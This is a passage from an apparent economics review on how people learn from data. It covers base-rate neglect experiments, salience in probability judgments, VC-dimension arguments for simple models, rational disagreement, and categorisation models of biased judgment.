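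Hanna and colleagues consider several other explanations. If cutting pods to size were not worth the labour, the farmers would have had no reason to respond to the summary. The differences also seem large enough to see, since the pods on a single plot typically spanned 39 grams, over a third of the average weight. The researchers doubt that the farmers couldn't do the necessary arithmetic, because 83 percent of them were literate and they had the spacing right. This argument is less convincing, because half of the farmers had learned the trade from their parents and may have inherited the right spacing without calculating anything.

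The design raises two further doubts. The summary contained a recommendation as well as data, so some farmers may have just followed advice. This is less likely because only about 10 percent had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the advice of the government or a non-governmental organisation, but it remains possible. Also, every farmer who had a trial later received the summary, so the effect of the trial alone after two more months is unknown.

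The same method would work in other trades. Hanna and colleagues point to Indian textile plants where free consulting raised productivity by 17 percent, partly through simple advice such as clearing rubbish from the floor and recording defects for each design. They suggest asking managers beforehand how often anyone cleans the floor. If inattention explains the gain, the advice should help most in plants where the manager doesn't know the answer.

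### When knowing the figures makes learning harder

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging it from new evidence. Unlike the farmers, who lacked a fact about their own work, the people in this study had all the relevant facts from the start but used them wrongly.

In their experiment, a computer picked one of 100 projects, of which 15 were successes and 85 were failures, and ran a test that gave the right result 80 percent of the time. Participants stated the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive and if it was negative. On average, 12 of the successes and 17 of the failures would test positive, so the first answer should be 12/29, or 41 percent. The second should be 3/71, or 4 percent. Someone who ignores how rare successes are will answer 80 percent and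 20 percent.

Half of the 128 students knew these figures. The other half had the same description of the task without the numbers. All the students then completed 200 rounds with the same probabilities. In each round, they saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. A list of all past outcomes stayed on the screen, and the students' answers did not affect what they saw.

In the first round, 56 percent of the informed students answered 80 and 20, and only 5 percent gave the correct pair. The informed students' average answer for a positive test fell from 64 percent to 54 percent over the 200 rounds, still an error of 13 points. The uninformed students started at 60 percent, mostly by guessing, and finished at 46 percent, an error of 5 points. So the students who could have calculated the answer from the start ended up further from it than those who had to learn it from experience.

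The difference came from the students who began with 80 and 20. These students' final average for a positive test was 61, against 45 for the other informed students, according to an earlier draft, *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2022). Thirteen percent of the informed students gave exactly 80 and 20 in both the first and last rounds.

Extra versions of the experiment help to explain why. In one, the computer told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, without saying what the right ones were. In two others, students saw a running table of how often projects had succeeded after each test result. The average answers for a positive test in round 200 were:

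| Version | Figures known | Figures unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 46 |
| Warning after round 1 | 43 | not run |
| Running table of results | 44 | 41 |

Students who were told the 80 and 20 figures at the start learned about as well as anyone once they had the warning, so they could learn from the results. Confidence in an answer that seemed to follow from the facts had held them back. Students without the figures knew they were guessing, so they had a reason to keep watching. Esponda and colleagues let people fix their answers for all remaining rounds, though doing so did not let them leave early. Half of those who knew the figures fixed their answers within about 20 rounds, and only 4 percent watched to the end. Of those who did not know the figures, 94 percent watched more than 20 rounds and 31 percent watched all of them.

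Confidence can slow learning in two ways, because a confident person gives less weight to the evidence she takes in and also takes in less of it. To separate the two, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the average answers:

belief = (η p₀ + σ n f) / (η + σ n)

Here p₀ is the first answer, f is the observed frequency of success, n is the number of relevant observations, η is the strength of the initial belief and σ is the share of the observations that a person takes in. For positive tests, they estimated η at 4.2 for informed students and 2.2 for uninformed students, and σ at 0.10 for informed students and 0.18 for uninformed students. About 59 of the 200 tests are positive. The formula then gives a final belief of 51 percent for the informed students and 45 percent for the uninformed. If the informed students had kept the same confidence in their initial belief but been as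 attentive as the uninformed, their final belief would have been 48 percent, so stronger initial beliefs and lower attention each account for about half of the gap.

By these estimates, the average informed student would eventually find the right answer, but would need about 1,500 rounds to come within two points of it. That figure is too low for any student who has stopped looking. The failure also differs from the one in Schwartzstein's theory, where people never store the neglected variable. The students here had the outcomes on the screen the whole time but didn't count them.

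Knowing the figures did help later. The researchers showed everyone a summary of the results, then gave both groups a new problem and told them that 95 percent of projects were successes and the test was 85 percent reliable. About 47 percent of the previously uninformed students ignored the base rate, compared with 25 percent of those who had already seen such an answer turn out wrong. Even so, the experienced group put the chance of success after a negative test at 41 percent on average, when the correct figure was 77 percent.

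Esponda and colleagues found the same pattern in a voting problem. A safe option paid $6. A risky option paid either $10 or nothing, and took effect only if both the participant and a computer voted for it. The computer voted for the risky option only when it would pay $10, so voting for it could never earn a participant less than $6. After 99 rounds, 57 percent of those who knew these facts voted for the risky option, compared with 75 percent of those who did not. The plain description had made a wrong interpretation look obvious. When the researchers described the same options in a deliberately complicated way, participants who knew the facts were less confident, and 70 percent of them ended up voting correctly.

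### How wording changes the error

Neither experiment explains why people notice one feature of a situation before another. *How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on salience, the tendency of a feature to draw attention whether or not it is relevant. In the paper's model, a person describes each hypothesis by a few salient features and uses only the statistics that go with those features.

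One source of salience is contrast. A feature has high contrast if attending to it alone would strongly favour one hypothesis over the other. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that a person would then assign to the two hypotheses, the contrast is

|P₁ − P₂| / (P₁ + P₂)

Suppose someone must judge whether a fair coin is more likely to produce heads-heads or tails-heads. The two are equally likely, and a person who thinks about the individual flips will say so. A person who thinks about the share of heads instead compares "all heads", which has a probability of 1/4, with "half heads", which has a probability of 1/2. She therefore gives heads-heads a one-in-three chance. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a balanced sequence is likelier than an unbalanced one. The contrast is 1/3 for the share of heads and zero for the individual flips.

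With six flips, the comparison is between a 1/64 chance of all heads and a 20/64 chance of half heads. The contrast rises to 0.90, and the mistaken answer falls to 1/21, or about 5 percent. As the model predicts, the share of people who correctly answered 50 percent fell from 55 percent with two flips to 41 percent with six, and more answers were near 5 percent.

The other source is prominence, which depends on the description of the problem. Bordalo and colleagues asked some people to compare six heads with five heads followed by a tail, and 54 percent answered correctly. They told others that the first five flips were heads and asked about the last one. This version is logically the same but draws attention to a single flip, and 68 percent answered correctly.

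A change of description can also turn one bias into its opposite. Suppose a computer chooses urn A with probability 25 percent and urn B with probability 75 percent. Urn A is 80 percent green and 20 percent blue, and urn B is the reverse. The computer draws a green ball. How likely is it that the ball came from A? The answer depends on what a person attends to:

| Attention to | Weights for A and B | Answer |
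|---|---|---|
| The choice of urn | 25 : 75 | 25% |
| The colour of the ball | 80 : 20 | 80% |
| Whether the ball matches the urn's main colour | 80 : 20 | 80% |
| Both the choice of urn and the colour | 20 : 15 | 57% |
| None of these | equal | 50% |

The correct answer is 57 percent. With this wording, many people answered 25 and others answered 50 or 80. The average was 52, so people as a group reacted too little to the ball.

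In the taxicab version, a quarter of a city's cabs are Green and the rest are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time reports that a Green cab caused an accident. The numbers and the correct answer are the same as before, but the wording emphasises whether the report matches the cab. Many more people answered about 80 percent, and on average people overreacted to the report. A theory in which people always underweight new evidence, or always neglect base rates, cannot explain both results.

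The two stories differ in many ways, so Bordalo and colleagues also changed the wording within the urn problem. They named the containers the Green Jar and the Blue Jar and told participants that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80 percent of the time. The ratio of 80 percent answers to 25 percent answers rose from 0.8 under the original wording to 2.2 under the new one. The share of people who reported attending only to the match rose from 7.1 to 17.8 percent, and the share who attended to both relevant features fell from 22.1 to 4.0 percent. Conversely, when the taxicab story called the witness "very unreliable" but kept the 80 percent figure, more people answered with the base rate.

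The model also predicted an error that, as far as its authors know, no one had described before. If the question mentions only urn A, some people should multiply 25 percent by 80 percent and stop there, answering 20 percent. With this wording, the proportion who gave that answer rose from 7.3 to 19.2 percent. These people considered A less likely after seeing a green ball than before, although green balls are evidence for A. This result supports the model more strongly than its account of familiar biases does, because those biases were already known when its authors chose the features.

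The students in the project experiment may also have been responding to wording. A positive test matches a successful project much as a witness's report matches a cab, and the instructions gave the test's reliability as a single figure. If wording did influence the students, fewer people should give 80 as their first answer when the problem is described in terms of urns. Giving people 200 rounds of feedback under each description would show whether wording affects only their first answers or also their final ones.

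### Can salience be measured before the error?

Contrast can be calculated from the numbers in a problem before anyone answers it, but in the 2025 model the researchers have to infer prominence from behaviour. If they inferred it only from the errors it is supposed to explain, it could account for almost anything, so they measured attention separately. They asked participants to explain in their own words how they had reached their answer, had them choose from a list of features, and had some of them rate how similar different coin sequences seemed.

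The measures correlate with the errors. In the urn and taxicab problems, people who selected only the base-rate feature from the list were 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. But participants described their reasoning after giving their answers, and some may have worked backwards to a plausible reason. Selections from the list also did not show the predicted rise in attention to the share of heads when the sequences grew from two flips to six, although the free explanations shifted in the predicted direction.

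The similarity ratings are more promising because people can give them without solving the problem. A person who thinks about the share of heads should find a balanced and an unbalanced sequence very different, and participants who rated the two as more similar were indeed less likely to commit the gambler's fallacy. However, the ratings in this experiment also came after the probability judgments. A stricter test would collect ratings from one group and use them to predict another group's errors.

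To apply Schwartzstein's theory, one has to know which features people notice without any reason to look for them. Salience answers this only partly. Calculating contrast requires knowing how strongly a feature favours each hypothesis. The seaweed farmers did not know this about pod size, and nobody had given them a problem whose wording an economist could inspect, so only prominence is left to explain what they noticed. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that baseball teams undervalued walks because home runs come to mind more easily, but they leave the reasons for such differences to a companion paper, which traces prominence to visual cues and to the categories people know from experience.

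Hanna and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the farmers neglected pod size. The distance between pods is still visible at harvest, but a pod's original size is not. Experience with other crops may have taught farmers that spacing matters and seed size does not. The best size also varies more between plots than the best spacing does, so a neighbour's results are less informative about size. Each reason fits what happened, but the researchers proposed them after they had found the neglect.

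They also show that a complicated task makes some oversight likely even when people's hunches are good. Suppose each of N features matters with probability p, and a person suspects in advance that any given feature is important with probability q. The chance that she overlooks at least one feature that matters is

1 − (pq + 1 − p)^N

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.8, this is 46 percent with ten features and 84 percent with thirty. The formula predicts that most people doing complicated work will miss something important, but not what they will miss. The most dependable way to find that out so far is to ask them about specific features before any trial, as the seaweed researchers did when they asked farmers how large their pods were.

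## Why limited data favour simple models

The seaweed farmers never noticed pod size, though they had enough experience to learn about it, but people can also notice more than their experience can teach them about. Suppose a lender knows ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether the applicant owns a home. These facts distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, types of applicant, so if she has made 1,000 loans, she has seen about one applicant of each type on average. She could approve the types that mostly repaid and refuse the types that mostly defaulted. Even if every applicant were equally likely to repay or default, this rule would match about 84 percent of her past loans, but it would be right for only about half of new ones.

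She would be overfitting, which means choosing a rule that matches chance patterns in a sample and so predicts new cases badly. Using home ownership alone, her best rule would have matched only about 52 percent of the past loans, so she would have seen that it was nearly worthless. A person who understands this danger has good reason to base her predictions on only a few of the facts she knows.

### Learning about many events at once

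Al-Najjar (2009), in *Decision Makers as Statisticians*, studies people who learn as a classical statistician would. They want uniform inferences, meaning that a single sample gives accurate estimates for a whole family of events at once.

It is much easier to be accurate about one event at a time than about many at once. If the lender picks a rule before she looks at her records, the law of large numbers ensures that its accuracy on past loans will approach its true accuracy as her records grow. But she compares many rules and keeps the one with the best record, which is likely to have been lucky. She therefore needs past accuracy to be close to true accuracy for every rule she might have picked.

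A learner can learn a family of events uniformly if, for any margin ε and any small probability δ, some sample size is large enough to ensure that

|frequency of E in the sample − true probability of E| ≤ ε for every event E in the family

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true distribution. In the lender's case, each event has the form "this rule gives the right answer". The sample size may depend on ε and δ, but it has to work for all the events and all the distributions.

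Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that this depends on how flexible the family of rules is. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. She can approve or refuse any single applicant by moving the cutoff. But she can't approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. If she instead approves incomes between a lower and an upper limit, she can make all four combinations of decisions about two applicants. But she can't approve the poorest and richest of three applicants and refuse the one in the middle, so the dimension is 2.

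Apart from some technical conditions, a learner can learn a family of events uniformly exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Suppose incomes can take any value in a continuous range and the family includes every finite list of incomes, so that its VC dimension is infinite. After any number of applicants, one of these lists contains exactly the incomes the lender has already seen. All the applicants in her sample have incomes on that list, but the true probability that an applicant's income is on it is zero. A million more applicants would not help, because a longer list would then fit the sample perfectly.

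*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that some families with a single adjustable parameter have infinite VC dimension, so the dimension is not a count of parameters. A simple family can also use many features. According to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), rules that compare a weighted sum of d features with a cutoff have dimension d + 1. A lender who adds up points for her ten facts therefore uses a family of dimension 11. If she instead decides separately for each type of applicant, the dimension is 1,024.

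### How people with the same data can keep different models

When the family of all events is too rich to learn from limited data, a learner has to use a smaller one. Many smaller families are possible, and none of them is the largest, because adding one more event to a family of finite dimension leaves the dimension finite. The data therefore don't determine where she should stop adding events. Two people can choose different families, agree about the events that belong to both, and disagree about the rest.

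Al-Najjar proves that different models can remain consistent with the evidence even as the data grow without limit. The people who hold them may know each other's models and rely on the same observations. In this account, they are rational and have no cognitive limitation or bias, but their environment makes learning hard. The lender's environment is easier, because enough loans would eventually reveal the repayment rate of all 1,024 types. In her case, the argument can explain a long disagreement but not a permanent one.

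Disagreement can also last because public data often omit names. Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026), in *Rational Disagreement*, give an example with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. One has an 80 percent chance of low costs and the other a 20 percent chance. Past records of such pairs show only how many firms had low costs: both in 16 percent of cases, one in 68 percent and neither in 16 percent. Anyone can work out from these figures that the two chances add up to 1 and have a product of 0.16, so they must be 0.8 and 0.2. But the figures don't show which firm has which chance. The managers of each firm can believe that theirs has the 80 percent chance, and more data of this kind will never refute either group.

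Al-Najjar and Uhlig apply this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to finish on time even though they know that most projects don't. The explanation works best for someone with no track record. It works less well for an academic who has finished her last ten papers late, because she has data on her own projects. The theory's testable prediction is that such optimism should be more common in fields where people's prospects differ widely, such as entrepreneurship, than in routine work.

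### Giving up fine distinctions

Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, apply the same reasoning to choices. Their decision makers could use rules that respond to every detail, but they prefer coarser ones because they want conclusions that don't depend on chance patterns in the data. Al-Najjar and Pai measure simplicity by VC dimension. A family of rules that sort cases into the same k cells and give one yes-or-no answer per cell has dimension k, because the rules can label one case from each cell in any combination but must give two cases in the same cell the same label.

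A standard calculation shows how quickly the danger grows with k. For a rule chosen in advance, the probability that its accuracy on n independent cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With k cells there are 2^k possible rules, so the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most 2^k × 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 and solving for ε gives

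ε = sqrt((k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2000)

With 95 percent confidence, no rule's sample accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than this:

| Cells | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 0.60 |

If a rule with 1,024 cells matches 90 percent of the lender's past loans, she can be sure only that it will correctly predict at least 30 percent of new ones, which is less than she could expect from tossing a coin.

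Suppose her best rule with 2 cells matches 70 percent of her 1,000 loans, and her best rule with 32 cells matches 75 percent. A cautious lender subtracts the gap from each figure and chooses the rule with the highest guaranteed accuracy. With more loans, the gaps shrink in proportion to the square root of n. The first two rules' figures stay about the same, while the share of past loans that the finest rule matches falls from 90 to 80 percent, because part of its earlier success was luck. The guarantees, in percent, are then:

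| Past loans | 2 cells | 32 cells | 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 64 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 71 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 75 | 78 |

She uses one fact about her applicants when she has 1,000 loans, five when she has 10,000 and all ten when she has a million. Comparing three guarantees at once requires slightly larger gaps, but her choices stay the same. In other theories, people simplify because thinking takes effort or their memory is limited, whereas in Al-Najjar and Pai's theory, how much they simplify depends mainly on how much data they have. The amount of data matters relative to the complexity of the rule. *Model selection consistency from the perspective of generalization ability and VC theory* (2016) calls the ratio of observations to VC dimension the effective sample size. With 1,000 loans, this ratio is 500 for the coarsest of these rules and about 1 for the finest.

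The guarantees are cautious because they have to hold under the worst possible distribution. Suppose that 80 percent of the applicants of each type behave alike. The finest rule the lender could derive from 1,000 loans would then be right about roughly 62 percent of new applicants, which is twice the guarantee but still below the 70 percent she gets from a single fact. With 10,000 loans, the finest rule would be right about 78 percent of the time, but she would still be using 32 cells and getting 75 percent. In this example, her caution prevents a serious mistake when she has little data, but makes her about three points less accurate when she has more.

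### Why higher stakes can make rules coarser

Al-Najjar and Pai find that having more money at stake can lead people to make coarser distinctions. In the standard theory of rational inattention, higher stakes lead to finer distinctions, because larger losses from mistakes justify more attention.

This can happen if the lender will accept only a fixed dollar amount of uncertainty. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 more than a wrong one, and she insists on estimating her average profit from any rule to within $2. She then needs a gap of at most 0.2, and with 1,000 loans the formula allows 110 cells. If the difference rises to $20, staying within $2 requires a gap of at most 0.1, which allows only 23 cells. She needs more precise estimates but has no more data, so she has to compare fewer rules.

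The result depends on her tolerance staying fixed. If she instead chose the rule with the highest guaranteed profit, doubling the stakes would double every guaranteed profit and leave her choice the same. An experimenter using stakes to distinguish restraint from rational inattention would first have to find out whether people have a fixed tolerance or maximize guaranteed profit.

### Whether the lender is wrong about anything

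The lender who uses only home ownership may be almost certain that the other nine facts matter too, whereas the buyer of used goods never considers that price and quality might be related. The lender has ruled out some ways of using her records, but no account of how borrowers behave. Her model therefore need not be misspecified, even though an economist who saw only her decisions could describe them accurately by assuming that it is.

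A sensible simplification can still lead to error if a person forgets why she adopted it. Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, describe a researcher who can't interpret her findings without making an assumption. She makes it only when it seems plausible enough, but then updates her beliefs as if it were certainly true. If the lender likewise reasoned as if the other nine facts were certainly irrelevant, she could attribute the effect of a steady job to home ownership, which is the omitted-variable error that Schwartzstein's student makes. A new employee who learns the lender's rule but not the reason for it could make the same mistake.

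The two kinds of learner should react differently to more data. As her records grow, the cautious lender starts to use facts she previously set aside, and she would go back to a coarser rule if she lost most of them. The student who ignores settings makes the same forecasts after ten thousand conversations as after one thousand. This test is less clear when attention fluctuates, because a naive learner may then also improve slowly with experience.

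A sharper test is to give people a complete record of the cases they have already seen. The cautious lender learns nothing from it, because she already has all the details and has chosen not to use them, but a learner who never encoded a feature learns something new. Another test is to ask people what they left out. The lender can describe the facts she ignores and will admit that they may matter, while the student can't say where her conversations took place and is certain that occupation makes the difference.

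By these tests, the seaweed farmers were not deliberately ignoring pod size for lack of data. They had seen enough harvests to judge one more feature, and if lack of data had been the reason, the trials would have provided enough without a summary from the researchers.

### Why simple models inspire confidence

A person who really believes in an overly simple model may have an advantage when data are scarce. In *Competing Models*, Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017) consider an auction for an asset that is worth more to an owner who can predict a quantity y more accurately. All the bidders see the same n observations and update by Bayes' rule, but they disagree about which variables help predict y. The bidder who expects to make the smallest errors bids the most and wins.

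In one example, Dr. A believes only one variable matters, while Dr. B allows for 100, all of which do matter. They are equally confident before they see any data. After five observations, Dr. A has a fair idea of the one coefficient she needs, but Dr. B has learned very little about her hundred. Dr. A is therefore more confident and wins the auction, even though her model is wrong.

A bidder's expected squared error is the sum of two parts, the noise that she thinks nobody could predict and her uncertainty about her own coefficients. If the variables are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and n is large compared with the number of variables k, the sum is roughly

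s² × (1 + k / n)

where s² is her estimate of the variance of the noise. Dr. A's estimate is higher because she mistakes the effects of the other 99 variables for noise. Suppose it is 1.05, against 1 for Dr. B. After 1,000 observations, Dr. A expects an error of about 1.05 and Dr. B one of about 1.10, so Dr. A still wins. After 10,000, Dr. B's figure has dropped to 1.01 and she wins.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also simulated auctions with six variables, five of which mattered, and one bidder for each of the 63 possible combinations of variables. With one observation, the winner always used a single variable. As the number of observations rose towards 50, larger but still incomplete models won instead, and then the true model won increasingly often. They prove that in very large samples a bidder who leaves out a relevant variable never wins against one who includes every relevant variable.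 But a bidder who includes an irrelevant variable can keep winning, because she mistakes a little of the noise for a real effect, and this can outweigh her greater uncertainty about the coefficients.

If the bidders are all certain of the variance of the noise, and so never revise their estimates of it, then for any model with several variables there is a smaller one whose holder is more confident, however much data they have. The holder of the smaller model may see errors much larger than she thought possible, but like the coin observer who settles on 0.6, she never questions her assumptions.

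Unlike the cautious lender, Dr. A is certain that the other 99 variables don't matter, so she makes no allowance for leaving them out. The theory explains why people with overly simple models may end up in charge when data are scarce, but not where they got those models.

### What a better model is worth

Someone who suspects that her model is wrong may still not try to improve it, because she decides that more data isn't worth acquiring. To decide that, she needs some idea of what she would gain from the data. Eilat and Eliaz (2024), in *Rational Misspecification*, point out that this gain is harder to judge than the value of ordinary information. In models of rational inattention, a person knows how likely each state of the world is and can calculate the average value of a signal, whereas a person with a wrong model has no obvious way to say how likely each alternative model is.

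Eilat and Eliaz solve this by calculating the most she could regret not learning. She considers every alternative consistent with what she already knows. For each one, she compares the payoff from the best action with the payoff from the action she had planned. The largest difference is an upper limit on what she would pay for a better model. If the better model costs more than that, they call her rationally misspecified.

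Suppose the lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $100 on one that is not. Sixty percent of her borrowers repay, so she lends to everyone and makes $20 per applicant. Half of the applicants own homes, but she has never compared the repayment rates of owners and non-owners. The comparison would be most valuable if all the owners repaid and only 20 percent of the others did. She would then lend only to owners and make $50 per applicant, so her maximal regret is $30. She can rule out the case in which all the owners repay and nobody else does, because then only half of her borrowers would repay.

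This explains ignorance only when information is expensive. If the comparison cost $5 per applicant and she still didn't buy it, the $30 limit would not explain why. She also has to realise that the comparison might be useful. Weighing a few pods would have taken the seaweed farmers very little effort compared with what they stood to gain, so it is more plausible that they never thought of the question than that they decided the answer wasn't worth it.

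A person with plenty of data may still be unable to tell how well a complicated model fits. In *Constrained data-fitters* (Samuelson and Steiner, 2024), people choose the model that seems to make the data most likely, subject to limits on their ability to think or compute. Complex models can fit better, but under some of these limits people can't assess that fit accurately and do best with simple models. The cautious lender would need data on more loans to adopt a richer model. For people with these limits, more data alone might not lead to a richer model, but a computer or a patient adviser might.

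### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian might object that people can avoid overfitting without ignoring information. Suppose six of the lender's ten loans to home owners were repaid, and five of her ten loans to other people. Separate repayment rates for the two groups fit these records slightly better than a shared rate does. But if she starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, a shared rate makes the records 1.8 times as probable as separate rates do, so Bayes' rule favours the simpler theory. The same would be true for Schwartzstein's student if she stored every detail of her conversations. A Bayesian also doesn't need to select one model, as *Weighting Models* emphasises. She can keep the simple and complex ones and weight them by how probable the data make them.

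This objection holds only if the prior is suitable. Suppose the lender assumes that each of her 1,024 types of applicant has its own repayment rate, unrelated to the others, and that all rates are equally likely. If her only loan to one type is repaid, she estimates that type's repayment rate at two-thirds and learns nothing about any other type. She will approve the types that mostly repaid and refuse those that mostly defaulted, which is the rule that overfits. To do better, she needs a prior about which types resemble each other, but with one loan per type she has little evidence to base it on.

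A frequentist evaluates a method by how it would perform under every distribution that might be true, so the evaluation doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue for evaluating predictive methods this way, across all possible samples, all the populations that might have produced them, and all the populations for which someone might want predictions. The lender's guarantees are narrower because they assume that next year's applicants will come from the same population as last year's.

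A Bayesian can fairly answer that the worst case may be one that nobody believes in, and that preparing for it lowered the lender's accuracy by three points when she had 10,000 loans. Intermediate positions are also possible. *A VC Theorem in Product Spaces* (2026) poses the problem for a learner who knows that the true distribution belongs to some limited set, but not how likely each member is.

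The frequentist lender can't avoid judgment either, because she has to choose her cells before she can calculate any guarantee. Any one of her ten facts divides applicants into two cells, and the gap is 0.05 whichever she picks. If she compares all ten single-fact rules on the same 1,000 loans, the gap rises only to about 0.06, so she could use the data to choose among them. But there are 252 ways to pick five facts out of ten, and far more ways to sort 1,024 types into 32 groups. If she tried them all, she would overfit again. The amount of data therefore limits how many distinctions she can make without overfitting, but she has to decide largely on other grounds which applicants to treat as alike.

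## How situations are sorted into categories

A category is a group of situations for which a learner keeps a single shared expectation. Suppose the lender separates applicants who work from those who don't, but puts employees and the self-employed in the same category. Ninety percent of employees repay, and 60 percent of the self-employed do. If the two groups are equally common, 75 percent of working applicants repay, so she expects 75 percent from both groups. She is 15 points too pessimistic about employees and 15 points too optimistic about the self-employed.

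The errors have opposite signs because the average lies between the two true rates. Their sizes depend on how common each situation is. If 80 percent of working applicants are employees, she expects 84 percent, which is 6 points too low for employees and 24 points too high for the self-employed. In general, if the true rates are θ₁ and θ₂, and the two situations make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the category, then

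error in situation 1 = w₂(θ₂ − θ₁)

error in situation 2 = w₁(θ₁ − θ₂)

The error is larger for the rarer situation. The errors, weighted by each situation's share, add up to zero, so her forecast for working applicants as a whole is exactly right, and a check of her overall record would not reveal them.

If she believes that working applicants are all alike, rather than grouping them only because she lacks data, her model is misspecified and 84 percent is its best fit.

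### How many categories the data can support

Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, looks for the categories that give the most accurate predictions. A person sees one feature of an object, x, and predicts another, y, by taking the average y of past objects in the category that x belongs to. Narrow categories contain similar objects but few of them, so these averages risk overfitting. Statisticians describe the choice of how narrow to make the categories as a trade-off between bias and variance.

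A standard calculation shows both sides of it. Let σ² be the variance of y among objects with the same x, and let v be the variance, within the category, of the true average of y for each x. If the category holds n past objects drawn at random, the expected squared error of a prediction is

σ² + v + (σ² + v) / n

Prediction error always includes σ², which is unavoidable. Grouping different objects together adds v to the error, and relying on a small sample adds (σ² + v)/n. Splitting a category reduces v, but it also reduces n, the number of observations in each category.

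Suppose the lender uses income to predict her profit on a loan. The average profit rises steadily from $0 for the poorest applicants to $100 for the richest, all incomes are equally common, and profits on individual loans vary around these averages with a standard deviation of $50. If she divides the range of incomes into equal parts and has the same number of past loans in each, she does best with two categories when she has 12 loans, four when she has 96 and eight when she has 768. She therefore needs about eight times as much data before it makes sense to double the number of categories. If the standard deviation were $100, she would do best with only five categories even with 768 loans.

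Mohlin's general results support this, since the best categories get smaller with more data and larger with more noise. Daskalova and Vriend (2014), in *Categorization and Coordination*, also find that coarse categories can give the best predictions when a person has few past experiences. Peski, in *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization*, studies a learner who has no reason beforehand to think that any object or property differs from the rest. Her optimal strategy is to sort objects into categories and expect each member to share the properties she has seen in another.

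In Mohlin's account, the lender should make smaller errors about the self-employed as she gains experience, because she can then put them in a separate category from employees. Some limit other than inexperience must explain why a lender with plenty of experience still groups the two together.

### Why rare types end up together

In *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, Fryer and Jackson (2008) assume that a person's memory has a fixed number of categories. She sorts past experiences into them so that those in each category are as similar as possible. When she meets someone new, she finds the closest category and expects the person to match its average.

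Their main example is an employer who has dealt with 100 workers, 90 of them white and 10 black. Half of each group is highly skilled. There are therefore four types of worker, but the employer has only three categories, so she has to merge two types. To find the best merger, Fryer and Jackson code race and skill as 0 or 1 and add up the distances between the workers and the average of their category:

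| Types merged | Total distance |
|---|---|
| Black workers, high and low skill | 5 |
| Low-skilled workers, black and white | 9 |
| High-skilled workers, black and white | 9 |
| Workers who differ in both race and skill | 18 |
| White workers, high and low skill | 45 |

If she merges the black workers, their average skill is one half, so each of the ten is half a unit away from it, which makes 5. If she merges the low-skilled workers, 45 white workers are 0.1 away from the category's average on race and five black workers are 0.9 away, which makes 9. In general, merging n₁ workers of one type with n₂ of another adds

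2h × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where h is the number of attributes on which the types differ. This is smallest for types that are rare and similar. The employer therefore distinguishes white workers by skill but remembers black workers only as black.

A highly skilled black worker then looks half as skilled as an equally skilled white worker, even though the employer can see both workers' qualifications and has nothing against either group. A low-skilled black worker looks better than he is. Because employers undervalue skill in black workers, those workers have less reason to acquire it, and the average skill in the category may fall over time. Here the smaller group suffers because it is smaller, whereas in the theories of statistical discrimination that Fryer and Jackson have in mind, the majority could just as well be the victims.

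An employer who cared only about skill would have no reason to keep track of race. Fryer and Jackson suggest that she uses the same categories in social life, where she wants to predict other things about people. Categories that help her there can lead her to hire unfairly. Sorting by race gives her 100 correct predictions about race and the equivalent of 95 about skill, while sorting by skill gives her 91 and 100. She therefore sorts by skill only if a correct prediction about skill is worth more than 1.8 times as much to her as one about race, allowing for how often each kind of situation arises.

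More experience does not help her the way it helps Mohlin's learner. If she deals with ten times as many workers in the same proportions, every figure in the table rises tenfold and the best merger stays the same. An experimenter could compare the two theories by giving people more examples of every type without changing the proportions. People should start to separate the rare types if their categories depend on the amount of data, but not if they are already using as many categories as they can.

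Even within the theory, though, rare types are not always grouped together. Fryer and Jackson prove that people will lump a minority together and distinguish every type in the majority only under two conditions, which they admit real cases may often violate. Every minority type has to be rarer than every majority type, and there have to be nearly as many categories as types. With 16 types, for instance, a person needs 14 or 15 categories. With fewer, she may ignore the attribute that defines the minority. In one example, nearly all consumers are of one race, and an advertiser with three advertisements for eight types of consumer does best by ignoring race.

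Meeting more members of a group can even make a person judge them less accurately. In another example, people of one type start out in a category with a larger and very similar group. When their number rises from 70 to 90, keeping them in that category creates too much error, and the best sorting puts them with a rare type that differs from them in three ways. Their distance from their category's average rises from 0.696 to 0.712. The change is small, but it shows that familiarity does not always improve judgment.

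Fryer and Jackson find support for their theory in research on face recognition. People usually recognise faces of their own race better than those of another, and children and adolescents who live in integrated neighbourhoods are better at telling apart new faces of another race than those who live in segregated ones. In a 1998 study by Li, Dunning and Malpass, white basketball fans, who regularly watched a league in which most players were black, recognised black faces as well as black participants did. White people who did not follow basketball did significantly worse with black faces but recognised white faces as well as the fans did, so general skill with faces doesn't explain the fans' advantage. However, practice could explain it without the limit on the number of categories that the theory requires.

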